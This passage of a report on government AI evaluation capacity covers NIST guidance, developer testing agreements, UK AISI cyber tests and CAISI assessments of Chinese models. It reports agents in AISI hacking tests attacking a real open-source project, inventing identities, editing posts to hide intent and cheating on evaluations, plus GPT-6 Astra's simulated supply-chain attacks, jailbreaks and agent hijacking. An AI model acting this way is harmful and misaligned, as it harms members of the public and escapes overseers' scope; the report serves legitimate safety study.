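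The team began in April 2025 with 23 papers and drafted a list of monitoring categories. It also had three language models propose categories from the papers' abstracts, and used both lists to settle on a first version. It then held three online workshops, for 33 federal specialists, 26 invited outside experts and the 157 people at the consortium event. Consortium participants proposed their own categories before seeing the centre's list, then criticised it. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, while the reading list grew to 87 papers.

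Three outside experts, including one from the UK institute, reviewed drafts. NIST's editorial board approved the document on 13 February 2026. The document mentions no public draft or formal comment period, so the process was closer to a research project with workshops than to the process NIST had used for the framework.

The resulting document divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Most of it lists difficulties and unanswered questions in these categories, including who should do the monitoring and how often. Workshop participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, which the document was not designed to provide. It may help researchers decide what to work on, but it does not contain a test that a government evaluator could run.

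It was also published slowly for its subject. The literature search ended in June 2025, nine months before publication, and four of the eight authors had left NIST by the time it appeared.

Two other documents are closer to practical testing. AI 800-3 is about the statistics of test scores. NIST used results from 22 frontier models on three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to show that a different statistical model could often estimate the uncertainty in a score more precisely. This helps an evaluator judge whether one model has really beaten another. AI 800-2 covers how to design, run and report automated benchmark tests. NIST took comments on the first draft until 31 March 2026. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of civil rights and civil society groups praised the attempt to make evaluations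 more valid and reproducible and asked NIST to expand it.

AI 800-1 advises developers on managing the risk that people will misuse their models, which makes it especially relevant to frontier AI. The centre invited comments on a second draft until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated in January 2025. It then used AI 800-1's list of organisations involved in AI to help classify participants at the monitoring workshop in May.

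NIST also writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it hands to private standards bodies to develop. Until September 2025, it took comments on an outline for a zero draft about AI testing, meant to fit with the international ISO/IEC standards. In March 2026, the full draft was still listed as a next step. That pace may be normal for an international standard, but developers release several new models in the same time.

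### What became of the consortium

NIST invited organisations to join the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 and launched it in February 2024 with over 200 members. By December it had more than 290, including companies, universities, civil society groups, and state and local governments.

Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, the contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party share staff, data or equipment. Under the current terms, members must name everyone who will take part. The agreement does not oblige a developer to submit a model for testing. Members can contribute models, expertise, data or meeting space.

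In 2024, the consortium worked on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model security. At the December plenary, members presented findings on a voluntary template for reporting how they manage risk. Others discussed how to evaluate whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and how to strengthen safeguards against misuse. NIST's account does not mention any finished test.

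The consortium then became much less visible. NIST had expected to take new members in 2025 but did not issue a new call until 29 May 2026, when it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The monitoring workshop shows that the consortium did not stop altogether, but NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, said the agency expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August and was restarting the group on chemical and biological security.

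The relaunched consortium has six task groups. They cover chemical and biological security, a zero draft on testing, the labelling of data for a NIST programme on AI's effects, gaps in evaluation methods, weaknesses of language models in intelligence analysis, and templates for documenting models and data. NIST also gave the consortium a broader purpose that includes promoting the use of American AI.

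Members may publicly describe their role only in wording that NIST supplies, and they must send opinion articles to the agency for clearance. That wording includes "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". This largely rules out frontier model testing by the consortium itself, since nearly all the leading models are commercial products.

The centre, which tests models under other agreements, could still use a method developed in the consortium, most likely one from the chemical and biological group. However, NIST has not publicly identified any government test of a frontier model that came from the consortium's work. Such a test may have gone unannounced, because tests about weapons are often secret and NIST gives the complete list of consortium activities only to members. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary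 of the relaunch notice, adds that any national security research would take place in separate groups whose participants NIST would choose.

In October 2026, the data company Scale released DualChem through a separate partnership with the centre. DualChem is a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first from the partnership. An agency can run a benchmark on a model, which it cannot do with a reporting template or a list of open questions.

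### Testing agreements with developers

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda provided a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

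The centre announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. The centre therefore had arrangements with five major American developers.

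These arrangements give the centre privileges that ordinary customers don't have. Developers frequently supply model versions with reduced or no safeguards, which makes dangerous capabilities easier to measure. The memoranda waive the companies' terms of service so that the centre's staff can attack the safeguards. Both sides can share results in confidence, and the developer can use them to improve its safeguards.

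By May 2026, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. This is good evidence that the agreements led to testing. It is weaker evidence of the testing's quality, because a brief check and several weeks of work would count the same in the total. The announcements also leave out how early the centre gets a model, how long it keeps access and whether a developer can object to publication.

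The arrangements are still voluntary, as is the framework the White House completed in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

### Research partners and other agencies

The centre uses research and data agreements to obtain private benchmarks and information about how people use AI. Its partners include the frontier model evaluator METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research institute RAND, Scale and several universities. The centre may also share improved versions of the benchmarks, which would help other evaluators.

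The agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit software developer, addresses cases where a company does not want to hand over its model or an evaluator does not want to reveal its test questions. OpenMined makes software that lets organisations run computations together while keeping their own material confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research on using such methods in evaluations. If the research succeeds, the centre may be able to test a model with questions that the developer never sees. The agreement does not itself give the centre access to any frontier model.

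The centre also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, which runs USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes how the centre helps GSA develop ways to measure performance and security in everyday government work. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that this would include choosing benchmarks and hands-on testing. The memorandum gives the centre real users and tasks to study, but it covers systems the government might buy and adds little to testing before public release.

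The centre leads a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which provides expertise on weapons and national security. Its members include the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Their specialists can take part in evaluations and give regular feedback. The centre's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The centre can therefore use information that most outside evaluators could not legally see.

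| Arrangement | What the centre gets | Part of testing capacity it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with five developers | Early models, reduced safeguards, permission to attack them | Access |
| Research and data agreements | Private benchmarks, data and new methods | Tests |
| TRAINS | Government specialists and links to classified work | Staff expertise |
| GSA memorandum | Real government users and tasks | Tests of everyday use |
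| Consortium | Advice, comments and shared research | Mostly indirect |

### What convening adds to testing capacity

The largest gain is access to models, which comes from agreements with individual developers. NIST's reputation for consultation may have made companies more willing to sign them. But access evidently doesn't require a large membership organisation, since the UK institute has also tested models before release, sometimes jointly with the American centre, without running a comparable consortium.

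Partners have also given the centre more tests and specialist knowledge. They have done less to strengthen its permanent staff, whom borrowed specialists cannot replace. No partner has promised computing power for the centre's evaluations in the announced agreements.

The effect on the centre's freedom to choose and publish its tests is more doubtful. The government renegotiated the testing agreements to fit its priorities, and developers can still decline to take part. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes companies as seeking "support in evaluating their most capable models". A company may share more with a supportive evaluator, especially if the findings stay confidential, but the public then learns less. An evaluator that needs access to the company's next model also has a reason to avoid a dispute over publication.

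The consortium's 290 members and the roughly 400 responses to a NIST request about the security of AI agents show that activity and interest are high. They don't show how many people can run a difficult test or whether the government can obtain a model in time.

Wide adoption of NIST's methods would be a different kind of achievement, because it could improve testing by organisations that the centre never works with. There is some early evidence of adoption. In a July 2026 best-practice guide, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, referred evaluators to AI 800-2 for advice on testing AI agents. This shows that another body considers the guidance useful, but not how many evaluators follow it. Reports from developers or agencies that they had changed their tests because of NIST's advice would be better evidence.

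## The UK institute's published tests

The UK AI Security Institute mostly publishes test results, whereas NIST mostly publishes guidance. The institute's results are the best public evidence of what a government can do with its own technical staff. By December 2025, it had tested more than 30 frontier systems. In 2026 it published detailed results for named models, once within a week of the developer's announcement. It also learned that running dangerous tests in-house carries risks, after AI agents in one of its hacking tests targeted real people.

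### How a test campaign runs

AISI begins a round of testing by choosing a model and requesting access to it. In 2024, it said it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability. It tests models before and after release, as it promised in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*.

To test a closed model, the institute's software sends it requests, with the developer's permission. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that the institute received checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. Some were supplied before public release or had different safeguards from the public version. For hacking tests, developers let the institute switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity. The institute occasionally gets access to more than the models. In July 2026, it published early lessons from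 attacking the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally.

The institute then picks tasks to suit the risk. The simplest are sets of automatically marked questions. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Longer written tasks might require a complete laboratory protocol. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. The institute also employs specialists to attack safeguards, and runs trials that compare people helped by a model with people who have only the internet.

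A language model by itself only produces text, so for practical tasks the institute adds a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools. In the institute's first published results, from May 2024, the scaffold let models run commands and code, edit files and, for the harder tasks, use specialist hacking software (AISI, 2024). The best models solved more than half of a set of challenges written for high-school students. The institute also ends each attempt when the model reaches a set limit of tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes.

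A model's performance varies between attempts, so the institute repeats each task, usually ten times in the tests behind the Trends Report. A program can check whether a model found the right flag. Other language models usually mark written answers, and the institute has checked some of the protocols in a real laboratory. Somebody also needs to examine how a model got its score, because the institute reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

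The institute shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Developers can use them to fix weak safeguards or decide how to release a model. The institute publishes only some of its findings. It keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret and never publicly links many of its results to a named model.

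### Inspect

The institute wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and released it for free in April 2024, a month before it published any test results. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a method for the model to work through them and a rule for scoring. Inspect sends each task to the model, manages the conversation and the model's use of tools, and records what happened. The evaluator can run the same test on another company's model without rebuilding the test.

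Letting a model use tools is risky because a model that can run code might damage the computer it runs on. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains the usual precaution. When a model uses a tool, Inspect carries out the action in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the model's access to other systems.

The institute has since released a collection of ready-made evaluations, a framework for building hacking tests, and programs for searching the long records that agents produce. It also released optstop, which saves computing by repeating a test only until the estimate is precise enough. Outside users of Inspect include the evaluator METR, which moved its measurements of AI agents to it in early 2026. Meridian Labs publishes a version of Petri, a tool for simulating test scenarios, that works with Inspect.

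Giving away software spreads testing methods, much as NIST tries to do with guidance, with the added advantage that users can run it the same day. But people who download Inspect do not get the institute's private tasks, its early access to models or its experience in getting the best performance from them.

### The 2025 baseline

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compiles two years of the institute's tests and covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Most measures rose steeply.

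| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9% solved in late 2023 | About 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | About 40% worse in 2022 | About 60% better in 2025 |
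| Specialist time needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

The experts answered only 38% of the biology questions correctly, so a model that did 60% better still got about four in ten wrong. The self-replication tasks were simplified versions of steps such as buying computing power. Models did worse on the later steps, such as staying active on a new machine, and the institute doubted that any of the models would succeed in real conditions.

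In a trial that came closer to measuring real danger, the institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A feasible protocol is far from a successful experiment, but the institute found in separate internal studies that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

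The results on safeguards were less reassuring than the official summary. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* refers to "huge strides", a claim based on a comparison of two systems. A safeguard that takes a specialist seven hours to break is a serious obstacle to a casual user but a small one to a hostile state. The institute had also found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. Defences outside biology were often much weaker, and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

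The institute also looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. An automated search of more than 2,700 records from past tests found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, although models could sandbag when told to. The search might have missed a model that concealed its reasoning.

The institute did not name the models or companies behind its results, so a buyer could not find out whose safeguards had lasted ten minutes. Anonymity probably helped the institute keep developers' trust, and it was also justified because the purpose was to show trends rather than rank products. But it spared companies with weaker results public pressure to improve.

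### Mythos Preview and the 20-hour attack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Six days later, the institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A company's claim that its model is too dangerous to release may be true or may be advertising, so an outside measurement is useful. The institute could provide one quickly because it already had the tests, earlier scores and early access to the model.

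The law firm Stephenson Harwood made the same point in *That Mythos moment*, noting that the institute had run the same tests since 2023 and could compare results directly. This is true of the easier tasks, but the institute has kept adding harder ones, and its published comparisons on the hardest go back only to August 2025.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first looking around to taking full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

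Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

AISI cautioned that the network had no defenders or defensive software, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain first. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems, but that the test could not show how it would do against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview did not complete the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, though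 it got stuck on the ordinary office computers rather than on the industrial equipment.

That second result held for only about a month. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, the gap between three and six successes could easily be luck. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of progress. They came without a new model release, so a single test before launch may not reflect how the version people eventually use performs.

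The Trends Report was also becoming outdated on the pace of progress. It had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could finish was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026, the institute's estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The institute could no longer tell by how much, because only six tasks in its test set took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

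### What cheap tests miss

A token budget can change the result of a test more than the choice of model does. In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's fuller study in July, *More compute, more capability*, measured how models' scores changed with steadily larger budgets on the institute's own hacking tasks and on public tests in software, mathematics and other fields.

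Models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million. Raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved scores on software tasks by about 25%. Larger budgets helped most where a model could check its own work, such as by running code, and made little difference on a set of health questions.

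An agent typically uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the evaluator records a failure when the model has only run out of tokens. These long tasks matter most for judging whether a model can carry out a serious attack alone.

The institute measured the effect with what it calls the 80% time horizon, which is how long a task would take an expert if a model can complete it 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens. Among models from the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a body that ran only tests with small token budgets would underestimate both the danger and how fast it was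 growing.

MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quoted the institute's remark that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The institute's evaluations were not yet very expensive. One attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten attempts cost about $850. At the same price per token, ten attempts at a week-long task that needed a billion tokens each would cost about $8,500. The institute has £66 million a year and can afford that many times over. The total could still become large if it runs hundreds of long tasks on every important model and repeats them for each new checkpoint.

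Skilled staff can save some of this money. In one experiment in the Trends Report, the institute's engineers spent two weeks improving a model's scaffold. The model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, and the improved scaffold could match an unoptimised one using about 13% of the tokens.

The institute kept the 2.5 million limit for its long-term trend, rather than using a larger budget, so that older and newer models could be compared and because the best models would otherwise solve nearly everything. This is reasonable as long as readers know that the resulting figure is a minimum.

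### Testing open-weight models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, which the institute could test without permission, with the leading closed models. The institute used 70 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then ran the models on its cyber ranges.

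On the 70 tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its 2025 tests. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the tasks and did worse on The Last Ones than a seven-month-old model that had never been among the leaders.

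The gap is a rough estimate of how long defenders have before anyone can download today's best hacking abilities without the safeguards. The estimate was uncertain in July, because the models that GLM-5.2 had caught up with came before the large jump in April. An open model might or might not take much longer than seven months to match Mythos Preview. The institute also made little effort to optimise the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly.

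A full attempt at The Last Ones was also cheap, at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. These low prices benefit both evaluators and attackers.

Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, and the institute got past this by trying again a few times.

### The July 2026 incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an AI agent in a hacking test had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. They stopped the related tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

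The institute had been comparing a new cyber range with an older one, using seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol had 35 runs, and the other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their combined 44 runs.

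One agent caused most of the trouble in a single sustained effort. It researched the software project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people. Agents in other runs later found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

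The agents reached the internet without breaking out of their sandbox, because the institute had given them access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the agents' full ability. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended route. But agents misbehaved in some runs with complete instructions too, so the mistake cannot fully explain the behavior.

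The institute had reason to be more careful. In April, AISI had reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes worked out which organisation it was in, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together some of the institute's research activities. AISI had also built a test of whether agents could escape from sandboxes, but it had given less thought to a capable agent with an open internet connection, which doesn't need to escape. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, and the unsanctioned activity, which began on 25 July, went on for up to three days before general security monitoring caught it.

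The institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. Another testing organisation disclosed similar behaviour the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, said the incident showed that safeguards around testing agents were lax. The incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' powerful tools, though the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected this. The institute published a 35-page technical report on its own mistakes, warned GitHub beforehand and asked METR to review the incident independently.

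The institute also investigated why the model behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems. AISI (2026) published a summary on 23 October, the same day Anthropic published its separate analysis.

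The researchers could get this far with their own staff and simulations. An evaluator that only received the developer's results would probably have learned about the behaviour later, if at all. But the tests also exposed a member of the public to an AI agent, a risk that writing guidance doesn't carry.

### Security changes and a pause in testing

After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and most of its testing did not resume until the week of 1 October, about nine weeks later. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains the new arrangements, which the National Cyber Security Centre helped with.

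The institute made three changes. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. The institute also added real-time monitoring that can flag or block an action outside the agreed scope. Finally, it now designs tests and their environments on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, which includes checking that a model can solve each task in the intended way.

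The institute called this the first phase and said more work remained. The changes have drawbacks beyond the nine weeks. A real attacker can use the whole internet, so a test with restricted access may understate what a model could do. Monitoring every test also takes staff and computing power that could have gone into running more tests.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The institute continued some testing of new models during the pause. On 28 September, while the riskiest tests were still on hold, it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. The institute had tested OpenAI's model before its public release to see whether it would do what Mythos 5 had done.

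This time, the institute used Petri, in which other language models simulate the computers, websites and people that the tested model encounters, so nothing was connected to the outside world. GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers switched off, received an ordinary hacking test and an opportunity to go beyond it. In some simulations, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. It carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Constantin (2026) reports that it ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations.

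The 29.2% rate depends on the scenarios the institute chose and on the missing classifiers, so it is not the chance that the public version will attack someone. A model may also behave differently if it suspects its surroundings are fake. Järviniemi and colleagues argued that evaluators should still take such behaviour seriously, because Mythos 5 had often given bad reasons for believing it was in a simulation. The comparison with OpenAI's earlier models is more informative than the rate.

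The institute later built a harder cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and used it to test GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. The model broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The model's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave it a head start.

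The network also had no security team watching it. The institute had said in April that it would need defended networks to tell the best models apart, and in May that it was developing them. In December, its hardest range was still undefended, and a model had solved it on every attempt. Even with over 100 technical staff, the institute has not kept its tests hard enough for the best models, although it is hard to name a public body that has done better.

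### What developers and the institute keep private

The institute has generous access for an outside tester, but that access mostly consists of using the models. Companies do not tell it how they train their leading models, so it has to infer a model's abilities from its behaviour and can't easily check whether the model was trained on tasks similar to the test. The institute also acknowledged in the Trends Report that it often lacked the means to fine-tune models (train them further on chosen examples). A well-resourced attacker who stole a model, or downloaded an open one, could fine-tune it and might get it to do more than the institute had.

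People outside government and the AI companies can run Inspect, but they can't repeat the institute's most sensitive tests because the tasks are secret. This secrecy may be sensible, but it means they have to take those results largely on trust.

The published results are also not a representative sample of the institute's work. Its detailed reports on named models in 2026 were mainly about hacking. In October, AISI published two biology studies, one on whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information and the other on whether filtering training data makes open-weight protein models safer. Neither assessed how much a leading chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. The institute tests for that risk, but since 2025 it has published much less about it than about cyber attacks.

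## The US centre's published tests

The US centre also tests models, on about a sixth of the UK institute's budget. Between September 2025 and July 2026, it published four evaluations of Chinese models under its own name and searched its old test records to find out how often AI agents had cheated. The work is technically good and suggests that NIST does more than bring others together. But all four evaluations cover models that anyone can download, and the centre has published almost none of its tests of unreleased American models.

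### The first DeepSeek evaluation

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the centre to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The centre published the first report on 30 September. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. The centre used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them to measure performance.

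NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found the widest gap between American and DeepSeek models in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's security results were worse. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as the American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

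The centre also reported that the DeepSeek models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. One American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance, according to the centre.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The scores alone don't establish that policy conclusion. DeepSeek was already close to the US models in some fields. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%.

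### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. The centre tested it that month on eight benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, knowledge and mathematics, and compared it with GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the three DeepSeek models. The centre published the results on 12 December.

CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It solved 40.0% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. It scored 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, about ten points below Opus 4. But it beat every other model in the comparison on one set of competition mathematics problems.

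The centre did not estimate a lag in months. It tested for censorship in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so an evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind. The estimate used nine benchmarks and a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams.

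The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The centre estimated abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models, then converted the abilities to an Elo scale, the kind used for chess ratings. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

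V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The American model closest to V4 Pro's level was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

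The lag looked much smaller in DeepSeek's own figures. On the benchmarks the company chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. The centre had committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results. They included two non-public tests: PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, and a restricted version of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. V4 Pro did poorly on both compared with the best American models. DeepSeek may have reported only the benchmarks that suited its model, or the model's training data may have included similar questions. The centre's results fit either explanation, and both are good reasons for a government to have its own tests.

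The eight-month figure is still a rough estimate. The centre gave equal weight to five fields, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counted as much as all three mathematics tests together. It also ran only part of its hacking test on V4 Pro and estimated the full score statistically.

The centre's finding on cost had changed since September. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. The centre's remit and the minister it answered to gave it reason to want the opposite result, so this finding makes its other findings more credible.

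### GLM-5.2

The fourth report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated 8 July on its cover but gives the company's market value as of 17 July, so the centre must have finished it after the cover date. Both dates fall after the administration's June order to stop publishing such assessments.

The centre judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Going by these dates, it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

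| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% (estimated) | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| PortBench (software) | 43.8% | 41.7% | 78.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 73.6% | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 73.5% | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.4% | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% |

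Chinese developers appear to have gained two months on their American rivals between the two reports, but some of that gain may come from the centre's choice of tests. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro have nearly the same scores on most of the tests they share, and the centre had changed the set. ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weak points, was no longer among the listed benchmarks. The mathematics scores are also so close to 100% that they no longer separate the models.

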